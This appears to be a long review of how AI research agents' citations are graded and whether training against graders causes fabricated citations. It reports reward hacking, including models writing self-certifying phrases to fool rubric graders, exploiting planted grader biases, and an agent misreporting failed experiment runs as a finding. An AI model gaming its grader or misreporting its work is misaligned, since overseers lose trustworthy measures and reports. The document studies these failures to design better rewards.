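| Agent | Citation score | Factuality | Coverage of key information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | 15.9 | 44.6 | Not given here |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 58.2 | 76.0 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 | Not given here |

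Smolagents also had the highest coverage score of the three. Its reports were the most accurate by DREAM's measure, but they rarely cited sources, so they were hard for a reader to verify. LangChain's agent cited sources more often, but they frequently didn't support its claims. A benchmark that graded only citations would have given first place to the agent with the lowest factuality.

DREAM repeats only part of the research, and its verdicts depend on what its searches find. Ben Avraham and colleagues list retrieval bias, higher cost and slower grading as limitations. If the grader and the research agent use similar search engines, both may miss the same study, and the report will appear complete.

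The validation also doesn't test whether the checklist lacks the most important question, because annotators rated only the questions that were on it. They rated those questions highly for relevance (0.94 out of 1) and for whether someone could verify them (0.91). Without retrieval, the same agent's questions scored only 0.75 for verifiability. Specialists could test for missing questions by writing their own lists of essential facts and counting how many DREAM's list includes.

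### What do experts find when they grade by hand?

The research group Epoch AI grades AI models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports, data center research and research design. Each model had one attempt per task, no human help, and roughly the same background information as a new employee.

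The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the grading criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected all of the completed tasks or sent them back for revision if a person had submitted them. An average rubric score can hide this, because a report earns credit for the criteria it meets even if one serious mistake makes it unusable.

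One of these mistakes was in a computed result. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A citation check can't detect this because the finding came from the agent's own experiment. Rerunning the experiment with a larger allowance would expose the mistake, but so would reading the settings and the empty outputs. If agents had to submit their code, settings and raw results, graders could catch some errors of this kind without rerunning the experiment.

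Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the November round included newer models, but again none met the employee standard. Even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results fell short.

These results come from a few tasks at one organisation, and people grading by hand can miss errors too, as the students in *DeepFact* did. Still, Epoch's graders could judge whether an experiment made sense and whether a report emphasised the right findings. Checking individual citations covers neither. Replacing the graders with the models they were grading would be risky, because Mantell and Stewart report that the October models fell short on tasks that needed this kind of judgment, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

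## Does training against these graders teach models to cite without support?

Training can teach a model to exploit a grader's mistakes, but experiments so far don't show that this is why models invent citations. In controlled runs, models learned to produce answers that only the training grader marked as meeting the criteria, but those tasks didn't involve citations. In the closest test, which used search agents, rewarding agents only for correct answers made them cite fewer pages. Adding a check of the cited text slightly improved how well their citations supported their claims.

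Training against a grader that rewards plausible citations could teach a model to invent them. A common training method called GRPO makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question for which it has no source. Two include an invented citation and score 0.8, and the other six have no citation and score 0.6. The average is 0.65, so training makes the two answers with invented citations more likely. A real, supporting citation would also have scored 0.8, so the model gets no extra reward for finding one. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for reward while doing worse at what it was meant to measure.

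The argument assumes that the grader scores an invented citation above no citation. Training against a grader that ignores citations wouldn't directly encourage fabrication, but it wouldn't reward finding support either.

### Fabrication before and after post-training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi compared models at different stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Next, preference optimization trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also add reinforcement learning.

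Naboulsi used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three open-weight families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had a base model and three later stages. The models answered without retrieving sources, so they had to cite from memory.

The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Each subject had 100 questions of each of these kinds:

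- known: a suitable source exists and is widely cited
- obscure: a source exists, but few other works cite it
- unanswerable: no suitable source exists

A program looked up each citation in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation.

On the obscure questions, the share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The other two kinds of question showed a similar rise. This is partly because only 5% to 21% of the base models' answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% at the final stage. A model that gives no citations can't fabricate any, so the low starting rate isn't evidence that base models are careful.

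Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base models' after that stage and 17 times after preference optimization, and they didn't rise again in the last stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers and no grader scores its own attempts, so a reward can't directly explain most of the increase, although graders may have helped developers choose the examples. The further rise during preference optimization fits the reward explanation better.

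### What happens when the user asks for citations?

Naboulsi also kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. One version simply asked the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers:

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| 9 post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

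The two changes differ by 47.8 points. The base models' rate fell mainly because they mostly stopped citing when asked for citations. This response is odd, but it doesn't show restraint.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and the difference shrank to 41.5 points. The increase among post-trained models was almost the same (39.8 points), but the fabrication rate of one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, also rose when the prompt asked for citations, from 47.8% to 71.7%. The fall seen in the original base models therefore doesn't hold for all base models.

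A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for errors. To test this, Naboulsi used a third prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length but did not mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of these answers, compared with 73.8% when the prompt asked for citations. Length can therefore explain only part of the increase.

These figures include a correction to the original analysis plan, which accepted every citation that the databases had matched. When Naboulsi checked 20 of those matches by hand, only 12 were right, so the language model reviewed another 6,852 citations. Without the correction, the 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points and the 28-point gap between the citation and length prompts would be 13 points, both in the same direction as before.

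The way the study counts fabrication also inflates the effect, because an answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is fabricated. If each citation had a 40% chance of being fabricated, an answer with two citations would have a 64% chance of counting as fabricated. Models can therefore score worse by citing more, even if each citation is as reliable as before. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations across all 15 checkpoints, the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models fell from 6.8 to 2.3, where 1 would mean no difference. The adjustment can't neatly separate the two effects, because the request itself causes models to cite more.

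### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had publicly registered a more specific prediction before querying any model. If models fabricated only because they lacked the right reference, they should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions. If training had rewarded fabrication, Naboulsi expected the fabrication rate to rise most steeply on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably hasn't memorised it.

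The study did not find the predicted pattern, in which training increases fabrication more on obscure questions than on known ones. With 12 checkpoints, the odds of fabrication rose about 9% more per stage on obscure questions, with a margin of error from 2% less to 21% more. With 15 checkpoints, they rose about 7% less, with a margin from 14% less to 1% more. The first result was inconclusive because the plan had called for 23 checkpoints, and 12 gave the study only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size. With 15, the chance was 83%, so the second result is better evidence that the pattern is absent.

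This counts against the idea that models fabricate selectively where the incentive is strongest. It is weaker evidence against reward hacking in general. A grader that never looks anything up would give the same credit for an invented citation on all three kinds of question, so training against it could plausibly produce the general rise that Naboulsi found.

But a simpler possible explanation for a general rise is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that tries to provide two citations without being able to search will sometimes make them up. The length test doesn't rule this out, and results from another of Naboulsi's prompts offer some support for it. When the prompt included a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell to 31.9%, from 67.7% for the question alone. The models seem to have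 followed instructions to be cautious as well as instructions to cite. The two explanations may also overlap, since post-training often rewards models for doing what users ask.

To see whether a careless grader would favour the post-trained models, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and venue names looked. It preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of 3,600 pairs from OLMo 2, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards the number of citations, not plausible detail.

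That conclusion goes beyond what the test showed. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer had any citations and there was nothing else to compare. The preference model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48. Those 48 pairs are too few and too unusual to show whether plausible details matter.

The 86% figure also does not describe a grader that anyone used in training. The preference model learned from Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models, and seems to have learned to favour that half. Its result on OLMo 2 may mean only that post-trained models in both families cite more. The language models that Hou and colleagues tested did not clearly prefer answers with more citations.

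Naboulsi also trained a classifier on Tülu 3 8B's internal activations as the model produced each citation. Given one fabricated and one real citation from new questions, the classifier identified the fabricated one about 89% of the time. This suggests that the model carries some information about which citations are fabricated, which training might be able to use, though it doesn't show that the model knows when it is inventing something.

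The absolute rates are uncertain because the checking procedure missed 22% of the fabricated citations in a hand-labelled sample, and Naboulsi was the only labeller. The larger problem is that the study compares finished checkpoints and never changes the reward. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

### Do models learn to exploit a rubric grader?

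Showing that a reward causes a behaviour requires experiments that control the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for questions in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to satisfy rubrics written for each question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some training runs, and the stronger gpt-oss-120b graded them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

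Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated how many all three panel models rejected:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then fell to 0.36. Exploitation also grew in larger models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

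Some of the increase in rejected credits could be chance, because criteria that the grader passes at random make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But the model trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, also declined on an outside test. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b finished at 0.316.

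Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 criteria that were wrongly marked as met by type of mistake. In 33% of cases, the grader passed an answer that met only one of several required conditions. In 21%, it accepted an answer on the right topic without checking for the precise claim. A citation grader makes a similar mistake when it accepts a page that is relevant but doesn't support the claim. An agent might learn to exploit this mistake too, but the study's tasks and rewards didn't involve citations.

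A more accurate grader solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same three panel models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's. On a 1-to-7 scale, their ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

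The rubrics' weighting is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore gain more by adding claims than it lost when some of them were wrong. Most rubrics for research reports also reward coverage, so training against them could encourage unsupported claims even if the grader applied every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this mechanism is only correlational.

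### Planting a bias in the grader

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the grader a known bias so that they could watch a model discover it. They trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. One judge scored each answer with the rubric, and a second looked for an irrelevant feature:

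- training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus, where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't

The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format, and each run had one of them. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The rubric score without the bonus was the reference.

Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The training reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Models trained with the bonus also did worse on separate tests than models trained without it. With a bonus for self-praise, for example, accuracy on an instruction-following test was 23.7%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary rubric training and 31.7% before any of this training.

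On the health questions, the model began exploiting the bonus for blessings at about step 68 but the one for self-praise only at about step 460. Wang and colleagues found that biases took longer to emerge when good answers rarely contained the rewarded feature early in training. The two runs without hacking may have been too short, because the model seldom produced the rewarded feature on its own. Features that the model could easily produce also spread faster once it had discovered them.

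If these patterns apply to citations, a model would probably discover a bonus for them quickly, because good research reports usually contain citations and text that looks like a citation is easy to write. But Wang and colleagues didn't test a citation bonus, and six runs with one small model can't establish a general rule. They also added the bias deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often real graders have one.

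They then tested whether an agent could detect when hacking began. The agent had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version compared early and late answers and found the starting point in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time each missed three of the six.

Unsupported citations would be harder to detect from the training records. Self-praise is visible in the text, but an invented reference can look the same as a real one. A monitor reading only those records might notice that answers had begun to cite more, but it would have to look up the sources to tell whether they exist and support the claims.

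### DR Tulu: a reward for supported citations

Some developers already include citations in the reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3-8B. Its main reward came from rubrics that changed during training, and the agent also earned smaller rewards for searching, correct formatting and good citations. The citation reward was:

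- citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that match a real search result

A grader reads the snippets cited for each claim and scores their support for it as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none), and their relevance as 1 or 0. The claim score is 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance). An uncited claim scores 1 if it doesn't need a citation and 0 if it does.

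The formula gives these results for a report in which every claim needs a citation:

| Citations in the report | Average claim score | Share matching a real result | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give full support | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| All give partial support | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All are relevant, but none gives support | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| All are invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

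An agent earns the most by finding support and gets nothing for inventing a source. But the formula still rewards a plausible citation over none, because an agent that can't find support earns 0.4 for citing real search results anyway and 0 for leaving its claims uncited. One real citation earns the full 0.4, so the agent has little reason to add many unsupported ones. However, extra citations on a supported claim usually wouldn't lower the score, because the grader reads all of that claim's snippets together.

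The agent's score on ScholarQA-CS2, where citations make up half of the total, rose from 72.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 88.3 after reinforcement learning. Even with perfect scores for content, a total of 88.3 requires citation precision and recall to average at least 77. This suggests the agent hasn't learned to cite without support. But the benchmark's grader reads excerpts supplied by the agent and tends to be lenient, and the training reward uses a similar check, so the agent may have partly learned what such graders accept.

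The citation reward may not have caused the improvement. Shao and colleagues split one training run into versions with and without it, and the two performed comparably. The researchers credit the gains to the rubrics, whose grader saw the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the sources. This is some evidence that training against a grader that can't see the sources doesn't always damage citations. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that neither version had benefited from the citation reward before the split. The versions' citations could also differ in quality even though their overall scores were similar.

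Shao and colleagues also describe how an agent can exploit a support check without inventing anything, by copying retrieved text word for word. This makes its claims easy to support but produces a poor report. Their changing rubrics can penalize such copying. The models with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on the benchmarks, and the researchers suspect that some had learned which features the training grader rewards.

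### What happens when citations earn nothing?

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, compared search agents trained with and without a citation check. Their questions had short answers but required several steps of research. One agent earned a reward only for the correct final answer. The other could earn more by also showing how it got there:

- reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts established ÷ highest share in the group)

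"Correct" is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations. A fact counts as established only if the agent names the people, places or things involved, the text it has seen from its cited pages supports the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts.

Zhang and colleagues then compared agents with 30 billion parameters on questions that all of them had answered correctly. Each question had about ten facts to establish. The last column divides the number of supported facts by the number for which the agent had given all the names:

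| Training | Pages cited | Facts with all names given | Facts supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 78% |
| Reward for the answer only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 71% |
| Reward with citation check | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 80% |

The agent rewarded only for its answers cited fewer pages rather than learning to add impressive citations, and the pages it cited supported a smaller share of its facts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, because the agent could often guess the answer from the last few clues without checking the rest. We would expect this from a reward that ignores citations.

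The citation check raised support only slightly above its starting level, but it prevented the decline. Because the grader pooled the text from all the cited pages, agents could pad their answers with extra citations, which could raise their scores and would rarely lower them. Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 pages per answer to prevent this, but the trained agent cited only 4.3 on average, so these results show no sign of padding.

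The agents did find another weakness when the researchers removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer: they learned to name things that fitted individual facts but had nothing to do with the final answer. For example, if a question asked about a chemist born in Riga who later won a certain prize, an agent could cite one page about a chemist from Riga and another about a different person who won the prize. Both citations would support their facts but be useless as evidence for the answer. Without the requirement, the smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

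The grader appears reliable enough for these comparisons, since its judgements of whether the cited text supported a fact matched people's in 95% of 164 checks. But the researchers used the same kind of check for training and for the results in the table, which may favour the agent trained on it. The questions also had short answers. When Zhang and colleagues had the agents write full reports for DeepResearchBench, training with the citation check raised the overall score from 39.3 to 42.0, but that score doesn't take citations into account.

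This experiment shows what can happen when citations aren't rewarded, but it doesn't test the original worry, which was about graders that reward citations without checking them. Testing that would require a third agent, trained from the same starting model on the same questions, but rewarded for citations that merely look right. If that agent cited more pages than the other two while a smaller share of its facts had support, the reward would be the likely cause.

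## Which grading rules make supported claims pay better than plausible citations?

The rule with the best evidence gives a claim credit only if the cited text supports it. A version of this rule improved search agents in a training experiment with short-answer questions. Researchers have tested most of the other rules only for grading finished answers, and no experiment has compared them on long reports. Deducting points for bad citations could also work in principle, but if the grader rejects many good citations, the deductions would push agents to cite less.

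| Rule | Tested as a training reward? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Score support separately from relevance and presentation | No direct comparison | An extra model call for each citation |
| Make support a condition for credit | Yes, for short answers | A wrong rejection costs a claim all its credit |
| Require a quotation of the supporting passage | Used since 2022, but not tested in isolation | A short quotation can omit support that the page contains |
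| Give the grader search tools | No direct comparison | Slow and expensive, and gaps in the results can mislead the grader |
| Give credit for reporting that no source turned up | Only in tasks without citations | Agents may stop searching too early |
| Save each page as the agent read it | Used, but not tested in isolation | An old page can support an outdated claim |
| Drop random criteria from the rubric | Yes, for health and science answers | No improvement on citation criteria |
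| Deduct points for unsupported citations | No | Agents may cite less or hedge more |

### Score support separately

If a grader combines relevance and support into one score, a citation can get credit just for being on topic. In Leung and colleagues' test document, 79% of the claim-citation pairs were relevant but only 18% were supported, so at least 61% were relevant without support. Averaging the two scores would give each of those pairs half credit, while a separate support score would give them none.

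The grader's instructions also have to keep the two questions apart. Leung and colleagues recommend a clearer boundary between their own overlapping prompts. They also suggest having the grader assess all the criteria in one call to save money, though this might blur the boundary again.

A separate citation score changes an agent's incentives only if it counts toward the agent's ranking or reward. FACT's score, for example, does not affect the RACE ranking. No study has compared training the same agent on combined and separate scores.

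### Make support a condition for credit

Suppose a rubric gives a claim 0.8 points for covering a required topic and 0.2 for having a source that supports it. If the grader adds these scores, an agent gets 0.8 points for including an unsupported claim and none for leaving it out. If the grader gives points only when the source supports the claim, the agent gains nothing by including an unsupported one.

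The main evidence comes from *Chaining the Evidence*, in which Zhang and colleagues gave search agents credit for supported facts only if the final answer was right. They also trained a version in which wrong answers could earn this citation credit too. The table shows the percentage of questions that the agent with 4 billion parameters answered correctly on four tests:

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
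|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Citation credit for right answers | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Citation credit for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Giving citation credit to all answers did slightly worse than giving no citation credit. Zhang and colleagues explain that few answers are right early in training, so a wrong answer with good citations can score above its group's average. Training then makes such answers more likely.

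The experiment supports tying citation credit to a right answer. It can't show how much the support condition contributed, because no version gave credit for unsupported facts. A report has no single right answer, so its grader would have to apply the condition to each claim, and nobody has tested that in training.

A strict condition also worked best in a mathematics test. *H²R* (2026) describes a model that could earn credit for its intermediate steps as well as its answer. Accuracy was 45.7% when steps earned credit only if the answer was correct, 41.3% under a looser condition and 39.1% with no condition.

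*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a rule under which credit for grounding an answer in sources rises gradually with the answer's accuracy. The rule multiplies that credit by 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a perfect one. It multiplies deductions for things like redundant searches by the same factor, so a completely wrong answer loses no points for them.

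False rejections do more harm when conditions are strict. If a grader wrongly rejects 30% of good citations, a report with ten well-supported claims loses credit for about three of them. If all ten had to pass before the report received any credit, only about 3% of such reports would receive it, assuming independent errors. Applying the condition to each claim separately is therefore better.

### Require a quotation

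A grader that has to quote its evidence should be less likely to credit content that isn't there. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of this problem when they trained small models to answer science questions. One model first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and had been told to maximize its score. It then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

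After 600 steps, 75.2% of the model's answers contained phrases typically used to claim that an answer is correct or meets the rubric. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model described a derivation without providing one, added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and scored 1.0. Another model's answer with actual formulas scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A program then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A comparison model had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions instead of its finished answers, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

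The program contributed little to the drop, since the new instructions alone lowered the score to 0.422. Those instructions combined a warning with a demand for quotations, so the study can't show which mattered more. Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading only to measure answers, not to train a model.

The grader quoted the answers but not their sources, so this procedure wouldn't catch a false claim with a plausible citation. To catch one, the grader has to quote the cited page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) used this rule to study whether models with web search give up-to-date answers. Its automatic grader could pass a citation only by quoting exact text from a saved copy of the page, and it couldn't fail one. People decided every failure that required judgement. This protects good citations from an over-strict grader, but if half of a report's 300 citations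 didn't pass automatically, people would have to review 150.

The agent can supply the quotation instead, which saves the grader from searching a long page. According to Leung and colleagues, Menick and colleagues trained a model this way in 2022, with a reward that depended on whether each quoted passage supported its claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models do this without special training. They asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to follow each claim with an exact quotation from a clinical guideline. A program checked the wording, and a language model judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim.

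| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A rule that checked only whether quotations were genuine would pass 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims, although the quotations fully supported only 37%. Most of the others had partial support. The researchers searched the guideline sections that the model had read and found adequate quotations for 316 of the roughly 414 claims that had failed. A strict quotation rule would therefore have penalized the model mostly for quoting the wrong passage or too little of the right one. Letting an agent replace a rejected quotation would reduce these penalties.

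### Give the grader search tools

A grader with search tools can look for evidence that the agent missed or left out. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists several graders that use search engines to check facts. DeepFact-Eval shows that this can work, but it is expensive, at $1.16 per claim.

Search tools alone don't make a grader reliable. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models with web search, and the models did worse than guessing when they judged whether references were valid.

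In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the program that looked up citations in databases matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't tell a nonexistent work from one the databases didn't cover. A language model reviewed the program's 31,980 doubtful cases. If the model couldn't decide, the program's verdict stood, so an inconclusive search never cleared a suspicious citation.

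Graders can also rely too much on a lookup. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested four graders on whether cited documents were still in force. With a correct record of which documents had replaced which, the graders did nearly as well as a direct lookup. When the researchers removed some entries, the graders caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they had with the documents alone, and they usually didn't mention the gap. Labelling the record as incomplete or unverified brought three of the four most of the way back to their documents-only performance, including its false alarms. Graders should be told what their search tool doesn't cover.

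### Give credit for reporting that no source turned up

An agent that can't find a source has little reason to say so if saying so earns no credit, as in LiveResearchBench's coverage score. Partial credit would give the agent more reason to admit it, but only if the rubric counts the admission as a good answer.

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models write such rubrics. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied documents can't support, with no hint that the tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded both that answer and an honest one. A rubric failed if Opus's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and broke rules about what the evidence allowed.

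One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model's rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of 0.0%. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

Between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 especially hard tasks, 36% to 98% failed. A generic rubric that asked for a "decisive, well-cited answer" and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Rubrics based directly on the rules about the evidence never failed, but the final check used the same rules, so this isn't independent confirmation.

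The tasks most relevant to citations assumed a claim that none of the documents supported. Rubrics from three Claude models failed on 4% to 8% of these, compared with 52% to 60% of tasks where the evidence was too weak for a definite answer. A missing citation may be easier for rubric writers to anticipate than weak evidence. But these tasks came with all the permitted documents, whereas a grader of web research can't easily tell whether a suitable source exists.

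The failure rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for broken rules. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, the rate for one set of 45 rubrics ranged from 33% to 76%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for three rubric writers on the hard tasks, but at least 22% of their rubrics still failed.

The rubrics did better when no model was trying to exploit them. In a small test of best-of-N selection, another model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks. For 13 of the tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the top-scoring answer was honest in all 13. For the other five tasks, every answer broke the rules, so there was no honest answer to select.

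Giving models a way to admit uncertainty may help. Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 percentage points less often when it had to end with a fixed verdict line that allowed "CANNOT VERIFY" than when it answered freely. The fixed format might have helped for other reasons, and the model received no reward for answering "CANNOT VERIFY".

The main risk is that an agent might report finding nothing after barely searching. To prevent this, the grader would need a record of the agent's searches or would have to run some of its own.

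### Save each page as the agent read it

A saved copy lets the grader see the text the agent had, even if the page has since changed or blocks automated visitors. In *Chaining the Evidence*, the grader used the text the agent had collected from its cited pages, including search snippets and passages found by keyword. Opening a page returned only its first 10,000 characters, so a fact further down counted only if the agent had found it another way. This is stricter than checking the whole page, but it rewards the agent for finding evidence before citing it.

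The record also shows whether the agent opened the page. Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same saved search results. A citation contradicted the answer in 6.4% of cases where the model had opened no page, compared with 2.3% where it cited a page it had opened. The models chose which pages to open, so the difference may partly reflect the questions and models involved.

No study has measured how many grading errors saved copies prevent. The software around the agent should make the copies, so that the agent can't alter them. A saved copy can't show that a page is still correct. In one of Walters and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.6 Luna named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive five months after Enrique Lores had taken over, and cited an old article on the company's website. A copy of that article would presumably have supported the claim.

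### Change the criteria during training

When a rubric stays the same, a model can earn credit for the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this harder by removing a random part of each rubric at every step. They graded all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded answers to separate test questions. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the largest model's average late-training score, as graded by Claude, from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Peak scores changed much less, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Most settings had only one training run.

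Removing grading criteria at random (dropout) did not help with citations. Claude judged that answers met the science criteria about citations at most 0.8% of the time, with or without dropout. Dropout may discourage shortcuts, but it can't reinforce good citations if the model almost never produces any.

A variant that drops similar criteria together may suit research rubrics better. If three criteria all reward the format of citations, dropping each one independently half the time removes all three in one step out of eight, while dropping them as a block half the time removes all three in half the steps. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout. Yang and colleagues also suggest never dropping criteria that should always apply, which could include whether sources support the claims, but they didn't test this.

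### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose an unsupported citation earns credit g if the grader misses it and costs c if the grader catches it, which happens with probability q. If leaving the citation out earns nothing, then:

- expected value = (1 − q) × g − q × c

The citation stops paying when this value falls below zero:

- c ÷ g > (1 − q) ÷ q

If a grader checks a random 20% of citations and detects 90% of the unsupported ones it checks, it catches 18% of all unsupported citations (q = 0.18). To keep unsupported citations from raising the expected score, the penalty for each one caught must be at least 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6, times the credit for a citation that passes.

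The penalty also applies to good citations that the grader wrongly rejects. If it rejects 30% of the good citations it checks, each good citation has a 6% chance of a penalty. Its expected value is then 0.94 − (0.06 × 4.6) ≈ 0.66, so it loses about a third of its credit on average.

Checking more citations doesn't reduce that average loss. At the minimum penalty, the share lost always equals the false rejection rate divided by the detection rate, or 0.30 ÷ 0.90 in this example. A higher checking rate allows a smaller penalty, but the penalty then falls on more good citations. Checking more does make the scores less noisy. If errors are independent, the total credit for a report of good citations would vary about 2.6 times as much when 20% of citations are checked as when all are.

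At the error rates from the PwC benchmark, good citations would lose about 21% of their credit if GPT-5.4-mini graded them and 48% if gpt-oss-120b did.

The minimum penalty deters only citations that the agent knows are bad. Agents are often unsure, and deterring a doubtful citation takes a larger penalty. The table uses the same grader, with the credit for a citation set to 1:

| Penalty | Value of an unsupported citation | Value of a supported citation | Confidence at which citing pays |
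|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.94 | Any |
| 4.6 | About 0 | 0.66 | About 1% |
| 7 | −0.44 | 0.52 | 46% |
| 10 | −0.98 | 0.34 | 74% |
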